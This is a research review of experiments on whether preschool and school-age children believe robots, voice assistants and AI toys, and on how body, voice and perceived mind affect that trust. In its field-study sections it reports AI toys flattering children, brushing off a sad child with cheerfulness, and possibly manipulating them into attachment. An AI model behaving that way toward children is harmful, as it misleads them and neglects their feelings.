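*Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) includes a voice assistant, which has no humanlike or animal-like body. The researchers randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of four years and one month, to the voice assistant, a robot or a human. Each informant was accurate for some children and inaccurate for others. The researchers first interviewed the children about the informant's agency, roughly its capacity to think and act for itself, and then tested whether the children would learn new words from it.

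The children trusted accurate voice assistants and robots and distrusted inaccurate ones, but they trusted humans in general, even those who had been wrong. Having a body was not enough to make the children as lenient towards a robot's mistakes as they were towards a human's.

The younger children in Li and Yow's study were also more forgiving of a woman than of a Nao robot, so this leniency is probably not limited to one experiment. However, the cause could be politeness rather than the woman's human body.

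Children's beliefs about agency accounted for some of the variation in how much they trusted voice assistants and humans. But the interview came first, so it may have made children think harder about what kind of thing they were dealing with than they would have at home.

The similar results for the voice assistant and the robot also do not prove that the robot's body had no effect, because each of the six conditions had only about 30 children. Suppose that a body raised the share of names children accepted from 60% to 75%, and that children typically differed from one another by 30 percentage points. A comparison of two groups of 30 would detect that increase only about half of the time, and would usually miss a smaller one.

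### A hidden human

A person in the room differs from an AI in a loudspeaker in at least three ways, including body, voice and choice of words, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one. Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, added a condition that helps to separate these effects. They had 119 children aged four to eight make up stories with one of three partners.

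| Partner | Source of the words | Voice | Visible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI heard through a speaker | Machine | Artificial | No |
| Hidden human heard through a speaker | Person | Human | No |
| Human in the room | Person | Human | Yes |

The hidden human lets researchers separate the effect of the body from the effects of the voice and words. In an invented example, researchers use these three conditions to test belief, and children accept 80% of the visible person's claims and 55% of the AI's. Those two figures alone can't show whether the 25-point gap comes from the body, the voice or the words. If children accept 60% of the hidden person's claims, acceptance falls 20 points when the person is hidden and only five more when a machine replaces the person, so the body accounts for most of the gap. But if they accept 78% of the hidden person's claims, the body accounts for only two points,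 and the voice and words account for the other 23.

Xu and colleagues found that children perceived and communicated with the AI very differently from a human they could see, but the differences were subtler when the human was hidden. Children judged how human an unseen partner was by what it said and how it spoke, while appearance mattered more when they could see their partner.

This result is relevant to the proposal to give machines artificial-sounding voices to remind children that they are talking to a machine. If appearance generally outweighs voice, a child might still see a furry toy animal with a mechanical voice as a creature rather than a machine. But the only visible partner in this experiment was a real person, so it is uncertain whether a toy's appearance would have the same influence.

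Xu and colleagues measured how children saw and talked to their partners, but not whether the children believed what they were told. A made-up story contains few claims that a child could accept or reject as true. Children also do not always believe the speaker who seems more human. The five-year-olds in Baumann's study believed a robot that they knew was mechanical inside and doubted a woman.

The AI differed from the hidden human in both voice and words, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Having a person read the AI's replies aloud could do so. The study also did not include a machine with a body. A body might make a person much more credible, because children can see her face and do not want to offend her, but make little difference to a machine's credibility. To find out, researchers would have to put the same AI, with the same voice, into a robot or a toy.

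### The same voice from a robot and a woman

In *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) used the same voice for a robot and a human demonstrator. They recorded the woman's sentences and played them through a Nao robot called Naomie. Thirty French children aged three to six worked with the robot and 32 with the woman, who spoke the same sentences in person. An experimenter controlled the robot from a tablet so that it responded at the right moments.

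The demonstrator, either a robot or a woman, asked each child to point to body parts, such as an elbow or a knee, and to name others that the demonstrator indicated. The child also copied sequences of touches and identified emotions from pictures and postures. Children did about equally well with the robot and the woman in most of these tasks, but their scores for copying sequences rose more steeply with age when the woman demonstrated.

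The voices were more closely matched in this comparison than in any other described here, although the woman spoke live and the robot played a recording. But the comparison barely tests whether the children believed either partner, because a child who correctly points to her own elbow already knows the word and does not have to trust whoever asked. The woman also wore a face mask because of COVID-19, so the children saw less of her face than they would of a teacher's. Nine of the 73 children who began the study asked to stop because they were uncomfortable, so those who finished may have been more at ease with unfamiliar partners than the average child.

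The same set-up could test belief if the demonstrator named unfamiliar objects. Each child might hear either the woman or the robot with her voice call an object a "toma", and then hear someone else call it by a different name. If children kept using "toma" more often after hearing it from the woman, neither the words nor, for the most part, the sound of the voice could explain the difference.

### Robots that point without speaking

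*Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024) tested a robot that pointed without speaking. Three-year-olds watched it point to a transparent box with a toy in it while a human pointed to an empty one. Both then pointed to opaque boxes. The children asked the robot for help more often than they asked the human, and correctly identified the robot as the accurate one. But when they had to say where the toy was, they followed the robot's pointing and the human's equally often.

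The three-year-olds therefore noticed the difference in accuracy, at least in this experiment, and used it to decide whom to ask but not whom to believe. A study that used only the "ask" question would have suggested that they trusted the robot more than the human. The five- and six-year-olds in Wojcik's study showed a similar split with an Amazon Echo.

Goldman and colleagues (2026) found the same hesitation in three-year-olds across two studies of informants that did not speak. Five-year-olds endorsed the accurate robots even though the robots showed very little sign of agency, so children of this age evidently do not need a humanlike voice to accept information from a robot. Removing speech did not make three-year-olds more willing to follow the robot's record, which suggests that a robot's voice is not what puts them off.

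Being able to point also gives a robot a practical advantage unrelated to credibility. When a loudspeaker refers to "the blue one", a child has to work out which object it means, whereas a robot can point to the object. If children learn more words from the robot, they may simply have understood it better rather than trusted it more.

### Attention and learning

A body can hold a child's attention, which may improve learning without making the child less critical. In *Let robots tell stories*, Wang, Law and Yeung (2025) randomly assigned 81 children, aged five and a half on average, to hear stories from a robot, a tablet or a human instructor. Children who heard the robot understood the story better than those who used the tablet, and felt more positive about speaking and reading. They also paid more attention than either other group. The three groups did not differ reliably in how many new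 words they could produce.

Wang and colleagues measured learning, attention and attitudes, not trust. But their results suggest that a body could lead children to believe more of what a machine says by holding their attention. Suppose a child hears 100 claims and believes 80% of those she takes in. If she takes in 60 from a tablet, she will believe 48. If a robot holds her attention well enough for her to take in 75, she will believe 60, even though she is just as ready to doubt each claim.

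Other research on bodies and learning is mixed. The 2018 review *Guidelines for Designing Social Robots as Second Language Tutors* describes two studies of children aged three to eight in which embodiment had no significant effect on vocabulary. Children in one study learned only one word per session on average, and the other study tested only six words, so a difference would have been hard to detect in either. Raggioli and colleagues cite several comparisons in which robots had no clear advantage over screens, but also one in which learners recalled more words taught by a physical robot than by a character on a screen or a voice alone.

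Raggioli and colleagues are also concerned that children tend to see machines with bodies as competent and authoritative, and may comply with them instead of thinking for themselves. Vocabulary tests usually cannot show whether a child believes the robot or is just obeying it, because the robot teaches real words and nobody contradicts it.

### Does form matter once children know who has been right?

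The main evidence that form matters little comes from five-year-olds. They trusted an accurate robot over a human who had been wrong, whether the robot was humanoid, shaped like a truck (Cozmo) or unable to speak. The younger children in *Living in a digital ecology* also judged both a voice assistant and a robot by their accuracy. If children needed a humanlike shape to believe a machine, Cozmo and the voice assistant would probably have done badly.

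These experiments show that accuracy can outweigh form, but they don't show that form has no effect. In Baumann's and Goldman's studies, the robot was accurate and the human was not, so five-year-olds who cared somewhat about form but much more about accuracy would have answered the same way as those who cared only about accuracy. A stricter test would compare two machines that are equally accurate but differ in form.

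Such a test would need more children than most of these studies had. Suppose two equally accurate machines have the same voice but only one has a body, and each child hears both machines name four new objects. If children chose the names given by the machine with a body 60% of the time, an experiment with about 50 children would usually detect the preference. If they chose them only 55% of the time, it would take about 200 children. Both figures assume that children's choices vary no more than coin tosses, and real children's choices would probably vary more.

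The evidence also counts against the claim in its broadest form. The four-year-olds in *Living in a digital ecology* heard some of the humans make mistakes, and may have recognized them as mistakes, but trusted those humans anyway. Whether an informant was a human or a machine still affected the children's trust after it had shown how accurate it was. Accuracy alone did not determine whom the three-year-olds in Baumann's and Goldman's studies trusted either. The claim is therefore best limited to differences in form among machines, rather than between machines and people, and to children of about five choosing between informants with very different records of accuracy.

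In everyday conversation, children often don't know how accurate a machine has been. A teacher's familiarity swayed the five-year-olds in Corriveau and Harris's experiment only until she made mistakes. If a body works the same way, it should have the most influence when children first meet the machine.

There is some evidence against this. In the first round of Flanagan's guessing game, children followed the robot and the woman almost equally often. But each child played with only one partner, which tends to hide preferences, and saw that partner on a screen.

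### Screens, long acquaintance and soft toys

The children in Baumann's study also saw their informants on video, so they could not touch Nao or have it look at them in person. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, a paper mostly on another subject, summarises a survey of 12 studies that compared robots in the room with robots at a distance. Of the 39 effects in those studies, 79% favoured the robot in the room; for instance, people saw it more positively. The survey was not specifically about children, and the percentage doesn't measure how much presence helped.

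Presence could therefore make a robot more persuasive than the video experiments suggest. Di Dio and colleagues had children play with a robot and an adult in person and found no substantial difference in trust between the two. But both partners were present, so the comparison would not show whether presence had made them more persuasive by the same amount.

Most of these experiments also lasted only one short session. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, describes a longer study in which people trusted a robot and its virtual counterpart about equally, but tended to trust the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In another study, people trusted a robot and a smart speaker about equally, but were more willing to keep using the robot after it had failed. Neither result is specifically about young children. The rise in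 trust over time may reflect growing familiarity, which people could also develop with a voice assistant.

If children are similarly patient with machines that have bodies, they could keep talking to a toy after mistakes that would have made them stop using a loudspeaker. They would then keep hearing the toy's claims, whether or not they believed each one more readily.

None of these experiments tested the effect of softness. Nao and Cozmo are both hard plastic robots that children are unlikely to take to bed. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), children designed and tested AI toy characters on a website called ToyTalk, not in physical toys. The researchers chose a website partly for safety and to avoid problems with speech recognition. They note that touch and movement might change what children expect of a toy and how they behave with it.

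Children might trust a soft toy more because it is comforting, or less because they think of teddy bears as things to look after rather than learn from. Watching them play with an AI bear is not enough to show which happens, because they might have believed a plain loudspeaker running the same program just as much.

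## Do children believe a machine because they think it has a mind?

Children who think a robot knows a lot of answers tend to believe it more. Thinking that it has a mind seems to make less difference, at least from the age of about four. This counts against a common explanation of why voice and body matter, that a humanlike machine makes a child think it has a mind, so she believes it as she would a person.

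The explanation draws partly on research with adults. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when Waytz and colleagues gave it humanlike features. It also describes a study in which seeing a robot as humanlike was among the strongest predictors of trusting it and following its requests.

Mind attribution is the belief that a machine can think, know, feel or intend. It can explain why a voice or body affects trust only if the voice or body increases mind attribution, and mind attribution makes children more likely to believe what the machine says. Even then, the combined effect could be tiny. Suppose a lively voice raises the share of children who think a toy has a mind from 50% to 60%, and children who think this accept 70% of what the toy tells them, while the others accept 60%. Average acceptance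 would rise only from 65% to 66%.

### Do a voice and a body make children see a mind?

A humanlike body can make five-year-olds less certain that a robot has no mind. In *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023) showed 89 three- and five-year-olds short videos of two robots: Nao, which is humanoid, and Dash, which has a round body and one eye and rolls along the floor. Undergraduates had rated Nao 4.1 out of 5 for human likeness and Dash 1.7. The researchers asked the children whether each robot was alive and could do things such as think and feel. Five-year-olds correctly said Dash lacked these qualities but answered at chance about Nao. Three-year-olds answered at chance about everything, including animals and ordinary objects.

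Yet Baumann's five-year-olds believed both the truck-shaped Cozmo and the humanoid Nao. Children of this age may wonder whether a humanoid has a mind, but they don't seem to need to wonder about this to believe a robot.

*A Robot Is Not Worth Another* compared Nao with Robovie, a less humanlike humanoid, among children aged five, seven and nine. The children generally credited Nao with more mental abilities, and the older ones distinguished more sharply between the two robots. Five-year-olds rated Nao higher only on perceiving and knowing, not on feeling. At that age, a more humanlike body may make a robot seem better informed without making its inner life seem richer.

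A robot's behaviour matters too. In *Between living and nonliving*, three- to five-year-olds attributed more psychological properties to robots that responded to what people did than to robots that did not. An AI toy that answers a child's questions might therefore seem to have a mind even if it looks like a plain box.

There is less evidence that the sound of a voice has this effect on children. According to *Disclosure By Design* (2026), synthetic speech gives users a stronger impression of a person than text does, even when they know it is artificial. But that research compares speech with writing and is not specifically about children. In *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* (2020), Martin, MacIntyre and colleagues compared a friendly voice with lively pitch to a monotone. A voice actress recorded a Nao robot's lines in both styles, and each of 82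 three-year-olds met one version.

The researchers also varied how independent the robot seemed. Some children met a robot called Kira, which was presented as loving music and liking ice cream. Others had to press a button on a tablet before the robot would speak. That robot gave an ID number instead of a name and said it got its energy from the wall. Later the robot dropped a xylophone stick and reached for it. Neither the voice nor the apparent independence affected how often children handed the stick back, or how much they saw the robot as a living, feeling thing.

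The interview may have been too hard. If three-year-olds answer at chance even about animals, as they did in Goldman's study, their answers could hide a real effect of the voice. Also, handing over a stick shows that a child is willing to help, which doesn't mean the child believes what the machine says.

#### Not alive, but able to think

Children can also believe a machine thinks when it has no distinctive voice. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) told 37 children aged six to ten about a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures, and about a teacher called Ms. Shelby. The children then judged which of the two had produced each of 128 short texts and images. They were right 49% of the time, which is about chance, while adults were right 59% of the time.

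All but two of the 37 children said the SmartBot was not alive, but 18 said it could think for itself and 19 said it chose to do things. A child who knows that a machine isn't alive may therefore still think it has some kind of mind. Only eight children said it always gave correct information, so many of those who said it could think must have thought it could be wrong.

The same synthetic voice read out all the texts, whether a person or an AI had written them. The experiment therefore did not test whether children can recognise a machine by its voice, or whether a different voice would have changed their view of the SmartBot. It also did not test whether they believed the texts.

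### A chatbot, a parent and the brain

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) found that five- and six-year-olds thought a talking chatbot had considerable mental abilities. The chatbot was an animated red panda called Fluffo. The language model GPT-4 generated its replies, and a researcher checked each one before software turned it into speech. In the experiment, 23 children made up stories with Fluffo, with a parent, and finally with both together.

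Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. Fluffo averaged 4.4 out of five for knowing and understanding, 4.0 for perceiving, 3.7 for imagining and 3.6 for feeling. Parents scored between 4.6 and 5.0. Young children's tendency to say yes may have raised Fluffo's scores. The study also didn't test a less humanlike chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear how much the panda's face and voice contributed.

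During the storytelling, the children wore caps that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity. The researchers focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which people use to work out what someone else is thinking. Children who believed Fluffo could perceive more tended to have more activity on the right side of this area when they were alone with it (a correlation of .68 among 18 children). When a parent joined in, the same children tended to have less (a correlation of −.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that children who think a chatbot can see and hear them work harder to understand it, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies.

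The parent's effect is less certain than the two correlations suggest. The researchers measured activity in each session relative to the child's average over all three, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below it in another. Because mind attribution was unrelated to activity in the parent-only session, a positive correlation in the Fluffo session would almost guarantee a negative one in the session with both partners. The two correlations may therefore reflect a single result. The session with both partners also always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new.

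Children with more activity while alone with Fluffo also tended to report feeling more scared, though most children reported little fear. The researchers asked about mood only once, after all three sessions, and did not correct this exploratory analysis for the number of comparisons they made.

Children who thought Fluffo had more of a mind did not take more turns in conversation with it, and were no more likely to name it as their favourite partner. The study included so few children that it could have missed a weak or moderate link. It also did not measure whether the children believed what Fluffo told them.

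### Does seeing a mind make children believe?

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies, with 287 children aged six to nine, that tested whether what children are told about a robot's mind affects whether they believe it. The children saw pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and in how an experimenter described their minds. The experimenter said that one could think, remember and make choices, another could feel happiness, sadness and love, and a third could feel hunger, pain and tiredness. Two of the studies also included a robot that could do none of these things.

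Because the experimenter told the children about the machines' minds, the studies cannot show whether a voice or a body makes a child think a machine has a mind. They show only how children respond after being told about one. In the second study, 96 children rated the robots from 0 to 3.

| The robot could | Smart | Want to learn from it | Nice | Want to be its friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think and remember | 2.28 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
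| Feel emotions | 1.51 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| Feel hunger and pain | 1.34 | 1.51 | 2.02 | 1.75 |
| Do none of these | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

The third study tested which robot 48 children believed when pairs of robots gave different names to unfamiliar objects. Children younger than seven and a half showed no reliable preference between the thinking robot and the emotional one. From that age, they chose the thinking robot's names more often than chance, at an estimated rate of at least 63%. They never preferred the emotional robot to the one that felt hunger and pain, although children in the earlier studies had rated the emotional robot the nicest.

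Another 48 children chose which robot's example to follow when giving stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none. They showed no preference between the thinking robot and the emotional one. So the thinking robot had an advantage over the emotional one only in naming, where remembering things is useful.

These results fit a narrower explanation than the usual one, because older children believed the robot whose abilities suited the question and did not believe a robot more for having feelings. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi left the mindless robot out of the naming test, so they did not test whether children believe a robot with a mind more than one without. The mindless robot's low ratings don't answer that question either, because the experimenter had told the children that it "cannot do any of the things that you can do", which makes it sound useless as well as mindless.

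The naming test had other weaknesses. The experimenter did not say what each robot could not do, or check that the children had understood the descriptions. She also called the robots "the Mind robot" and "the Heart robot" when asking the children to choose, which may have hinted at an answer.

#### Younger children

The best evidence for the usual explanation comes from three-year-olds. *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018) reported that children trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, and more strongly if they thought the robots had psychological agency, meaning they could think and decide for themselves. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes the full research. Sixty children took the usual selective trust test with one accurate and one inaccurate Nao robot. Another 47 took it with two faceless machines that looked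 a little like plastic sea urchins and spoke in the same robotic voice when a hand pulled a string. These 47 children noticed which machine was accurate but did not consistently believe it.

The robotic voice was evidently not enough to make three-year-olds act on what they had noticed. But a mind was not necessarily what was missing. The Naos also had faces and limbs and talked with a woman sitting between them, and any of these might have helped the children follow what was going on.

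In this test, a child who favours the accurate robot more strongly also rejects the inaccurate one more often. Children who saw a mind in the robots tended to be choosier about which one to believe, not more trusting of robots in general. If mind attribution works this way, a talking toy that seems to have a mind might lose more of a three-year-old's trust when it makes mistakes.

The pattern did not hold among older children. Flanagan and colleagues asked four- to seven-year-olds about the abilities of the robot in their guessing game. Children who believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions had trusted it more, but believing that it could think, or knew good from bad, did not predict trust. The questions came after the game, so some children may have called the robot knowledgeable because they had been following its advice. Adults who credited the robot with psychological agency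 trusted it less.

In *Living in a digital ecology*, preschoolers' beliefs about agency partly predicted their trust in a voice assistant. But the five-year-olds in the 2026 studies by Goldman and colleagues believed accurate robots that had hardly any agency, so a machine doesn't need a mind for children of that age to believe it.

Understanding how artificial minds work is different from believing that a robot has a mind. Mao (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, measured how well 107 Chinese children aged four to six understood artificial and human minds. Each child heard a Nao robot and a human disagree. When the robot was accurate, children who scored higher on either scale sided with it less. Mao interprets this as caution, but these children were rejecting the more accurate informant. Neither score made a difference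 when the human was accurate.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Hoehl and colleagues in which older children saw machines as less humanlike than younger children did, but were more likely to trust the machines' information. If children believed machines mainly because they thought machines had minds, the older children should have trusted them less. But in Flanagan's game, older children did trust their partner less than younger children did.

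### Other ways a voice or body could work

A voice or body could affect whether a child believes a machine without making the child think the machine has a mind. It might hold the child's attention, or make the machine seem competent or likeable. These explanations can overlap, but each leads to different predictions.

Expressive robots seem to hold attention, so a lively voice might work only by helping the child take in more of what she hears. A researcher could test this by having the child repeat each claim aloud before asking her whether it is true. If the lively voice then lost its advantage over a flat one, attention would probably explain that advantage. Otherwise, the voice must have some other effect.

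Competence is harder to separate from having a mind, because knowing things is part of having one. But an encyclopedia contains many correct answers even though it cannot think. Children may see voice assistants similarly, and Haber and colleagues suggest that children treat them more as tools for getting information. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) found that most of the Scottish six- to eleven-year-olds they studied overestimated voice assistants' intelligence and were unsure whether the assistants had feelings or agency.

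An experiment could test whether children trust a machine for its competence or for its mind. Children would choose between a machine that can think but has never learned about animals and one that cannot think but holds a list of correct animal facts. They should believe the machine with the list if they go by competence, and the thinking machine if they go by mind. The researcher could also give two machines different voices and show the children that both have the same correct list. If a voice works by suggesting competence, the more confident or humanlike voice should then lose most of its advantage.

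Of the three alternatives, liking has the weakest support. The emotional robot in *The Minds That Matter* was the nicest but did no better in the naming test. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, children liked one style of robot slightly more than another (4.9 versus 4.7) but rated the two as equally competent and trustworthy. The children in Stower's study also liked the robot far more consistently than they believed it. Liking would seem more important if children were more likely to believe a robot that shared its stickers than an identical one that did not, even on subjects they thought neither knew much about.

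A direct test of the usual explanation would keep the machine's voice, body and knowledge the same and vary only whether children are told it has a mind. All the children would hear the same friendly toy and learn that a teacher had checked its answers. Half would also be told that the toy thinks about what they tell it, and half that it only plays back sentences. If the first group believed more of its answers, thinking that the toy has a mind would be affecting children's belief. The researcher would still have to show that a more humanlike voice or body leads children to think a machine has a mind without being told.

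## What happens when children talk with AI toys?

Some young children hug an AI toy, kiss it and tell it they love it. Others shout at it for not listening, and the same child may do both in an afternoon. It is much harder to tell whether they believe what it says, because researchers have mostly watched children play with these toys instead of testing which claims they accept.

Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that nearly half of parents have bought or considered buying AI toys. A separate Common Sense Media risk assessment (2026) notes that most parents want the toys mainly for learning. Those parents presumably expect their children to believe at least some of what the toys say.

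### From a child's question to the toy's answer

Suppose a child asks a talking bear how fish breathe. A microphone records the question, and speech recognition software turns it into text. Another program checks whether the child has finished speaking. The text goes to a language model, along with hidden instructions about the bear's character and some of the earlier conversation. The model writes a reply, text-to-speech software turns it into sound, and a loudspeaker inside the bear plays it.

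*ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling robot that waits up to ten seconds for a child to start talking. It then treats a second and a half of silence as the end of the child's turn, or half a second if the software classifies the sentence as complete. A four-year-old who pauses to think can easily lose her turn, and the robot did sometimes interrupt children. In an early version, replies took about ten seconds, and children talked over the robot or lost interest.

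If the software mishears a child, the model responds to the wrong words, and the toy's voice sounds as cheerful as ever. The child can't easily tell whether the toy misheard her, doesn't know the answer or doesn't care. A system that passes on only text also loses the child's tone of voice, so the model receives the same words whether she says "I'm fine" calmly or while sobbing.

An AI toy's physical form plays no part in producing its answers. In the ToyTalk workshop, children uploaded photographs of their own toys, which appeared on the screen but were not sent to the language model. A company could put the same program in a bear or a plain box, and its answers would be equally accurate.

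### Hugs and misheard feelings

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from the company Curio. Sim reports in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* that the children were three to five years old and that Gabbo's chatbot came from OpenAI. The researchers also interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to support the conversation.

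The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children hugging and kissing Gabbo, an AI toy, and saying they loved it. One suggested a game of hide-and-seek. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", it gave "a friendly reminder" to keep to "the guidelines provided" and asked the child how to proceed. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, told the child not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, but it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

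The researchers note that the cheerful reply may have suggested to the child that their sadness was unimportant. A three-year-old could also have concluded that the toy hadn't heard, and the reply alone doesn't show which. Several children became visibly frustrated when Gabbo didn't seem to be listening. It sometimes ignored interruptions or mistook a parent's voice for the child's.

Goodacre cautioned that the affection might reflect children's vivid imaginations. Children hug silent teddy bears too, so a hug may not be a response to anything the toy said. She worries more that children may start telling a toy, rather than an adult, about their feelings and get no comfort from either.

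The project also surveyed early years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and charity leaders. Some practitioners thought the toys could eventually support language development. Nearly half of the educators surveyed didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said the sector needed more guidance. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a preprint on early years workers' views of AI toys, reports that these workers feared the toys' unknown effects, particularly on children's privacy and safeguarding.

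Goodacre and Gibson recommend limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. They also want clearer privacy policies, tighter control over other companies' access to AI models, and regulation and labels that help families judge a toy. They say manufacturers should test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before selling them. They advise parents to research a toy before buying it, keep it in a shared room, play with it alongside the child and talk about what it says.

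The advice to play together is the most relevant to what children believe. Children in Vanderbilt's experiments accepted an unreliable speaker's claims when nobody offered another answer, and a parent in the room can offer one.

### From curiosity to teasing

Older children have treated the same company's toys more roughly. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) observed eight children aged six to eleven with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok, over two sessions in October 2025. The three toys had the same conversational abilities but different characters.

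The children began by asking the toys their names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said that its favourite number was seven, three children squealed, and a girl the researchers call Ivy hugged it. The children also believed what each toy said about itself. After Grem said that it couldn't draw, a boy called Logan wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note.

Logan seems to have believed Grem, but he had no other source on what Grem could do, and he lost nothing by accepting the answer. His note doesn't show that he would have believed Grem about fish or planets.

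The mood changed when the toys failed to respond properly. They shut down only in response to "go to sleep", so "go to bed" didn't work for a boy called Elias. He later complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When a girl called Nina asked Grem for a story, it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. She shook it, asked if it was awake and concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

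Children shouted at the toys, banged one on the head, called them ugly and dumb, and joked about throwing one into the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues think this encouraged the children to go further, because nothing they said had consequences. When Elias said he was smarter than the toy, it agreed that he was really smart, and he called it "fake".

Logan asked one toy whether it was evil. The toy denied it and called itself fun. "Is that what an evil person would say?" he asked, and the toy replied, "You got me there." Logan had seen that a denial is poor evidence when a dishonest speaker would say the same thing. He was also teasing the toy, but this exchange is the study's clearest case of a child questioning whether a toy could be believed.

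Most of the anger had little to do with false answers. In a comic about what might happen next, a boy called Joon punished Grok by putting it in water because it "did not work" and "did not listen". A child can be angry with a toy for not responding and still believe the answers it does give.

The soft body doesn't seem to have caused the frustration. Joon and another boy said Alexa "interrupts less" and "responds faster" than their toy. When an adult asked what would happen if Alexa had a stuffed body, Joon said that would be "fine". This is only one child's opinion of an imaginary product, but it suggests that the toy's poor conversation bothered him more than its form.

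The setting may have encouraged criticism. These children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, and the researchers asked them what they disliked. They also played in twos and threes, so a child who insulted the toy could make the others laugh. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Dangol warns parents that AI toys will give wrong answers, may flatter children excessively and could manipulate them into attachment. The researchers did not measure how often children in these sessions believed the wrong answers.

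### How children check a toy's answers

Joon and Logan tested their toy with maths, starting with large multiplications and making the questions steadily harder. Eventually Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5". The toy said it wasn't quite sure what he was asking, and he cheered.

Joon had found a limit of the toy, but its uncertain answer was justified because "sixtillion" is not a number. Like the children in Birch's experiments, he gave no credit for justified uncertainty.

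Logan later said that "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12", though he didn't say the toy was wrong. He seems to have expected a soft toy to know less. A cuddly body might therefore make some children less inclined to ask a machine factual questions, at least at first.

Children find it easiest to challenge an AI when they can work out the answer themselves. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) describes children watching an AI fail at puzzles they found simple. The children asked it to explain its reasoning and found that its explanation often didn't match its solution. Then they pointed out its errors and tried giving it more precise hints.

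Over longer use, children also adjust their follow-up questions according to how accurate they think an AI's answers are. *If My Toy Could Talk* reports this finding from a study by Oh and colleagues (2025), *Hey Curio, Can You Tell Me More?*, in which children asked an AI about a wide range of subjects. This protects children only from errors they can recognise, because a false answer that sounds plausible gives them no reason to change their next question.

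#### ToyTalk

*If My Toy Could Talk* describes the largest of these studies, the ToyTalk workshop. Over two weeks at five American schools, 76 children aged seven to nine turned a favourite toy into a chatbot on a website. They wrote its job, personality and rules, and chose its voice, volume, speed and pitch. The study did not test whether a toy's voice affected how much children believed it.

The researchers analysed conversations from 68 of the children and classified 1,541 of their messages, about six in ten, as tests of the toy. Sixty children tested what the toy knew, in 496 messages. Only 24 tested its feelings or friendship, in 62 messages, with questions such as "Do you like me?" The lessons account for some of this difference, because teachers had children question their toys about *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, a picture book the class had read.

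Nineteen of the 68 children tried to mislead their toys. One child said that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on Wednesday and asked where it found them. The toy answered that the caterpillar had eaten them on Tuesday. The child later repeated the false claim, then insisted that the caterpillar had eaten nachos. Children who try to mislead a toy this way evidently don't assume that a machine is always right.

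Teachers could also switch on a setting that made the toys get some details wrong, such as saying that a caterpillar ate five apples instead of three. Only toys with vague or inconsistent instructions made these errors, and the errors stopped once the child improved the instructions. Teachers used the setting on one day to prepare the class for a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives", which taught children to check the book, repeat their questions and notice how confident the AI sounded.

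The researchers found seven episodes in which a child and a toy disagreed about facts. In all seven, the child corrected the toy or restated the right answer, and in six the child kept pressing and tested it again. One child told a toy, "you're lying", and demanded the truth.

Children corrected the toy in all seven episodes, but this doesn't show how often they notice a toy's errors, because the researchers counted an episode only if there was visible evidence of what the child expected, such as a complaint. If toys gave 50 false answers, and children challenged seven and quietly believed the other 43, the result would still be seven corrections in seven episodes. To find out how often children believe a toy's errors, researchers would have to count every false answer and ask the child about each one afterwards.

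The same children's settings suggest that they like a machine to sound sure. Each toy had a "Confidence" control with three levels. At the lowest, the toy said things like "I'm not sure, but…", and at the highest it stated its answers outright. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* reports that none of the 44 toys in its analysis ended up on the lowest level. The average was 2.68 out of 3, so about 30 were on the highest level and the rest on the middle one, which was the default. Fourteen- to eighteen-year-olds averaged 2.29, although they took a different course, which was online.

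A child might choose a confident voice because it suits a brave dragon, not because it makes the dragon more believable. The researchers did not interview the youngest children about trust, but one teacher reported that a child said he couldn't trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten everybody's picnic. He was judging the character's behavior rather than the truth of what the chatbot said.

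### Eight days with a robot at home

Antony and colleagues lent ELLA, the storytelling robot, to ten children aged four to six for eight days each. Parents chose four words that their child didn't know, such as "clumsy", "orbit" or "gumption". Language models wrote stories that used each word several times and explained it, and the researchers checked the stories beforehand. After each story, ELLA asked the child questions and used a language model to reply to the answers.

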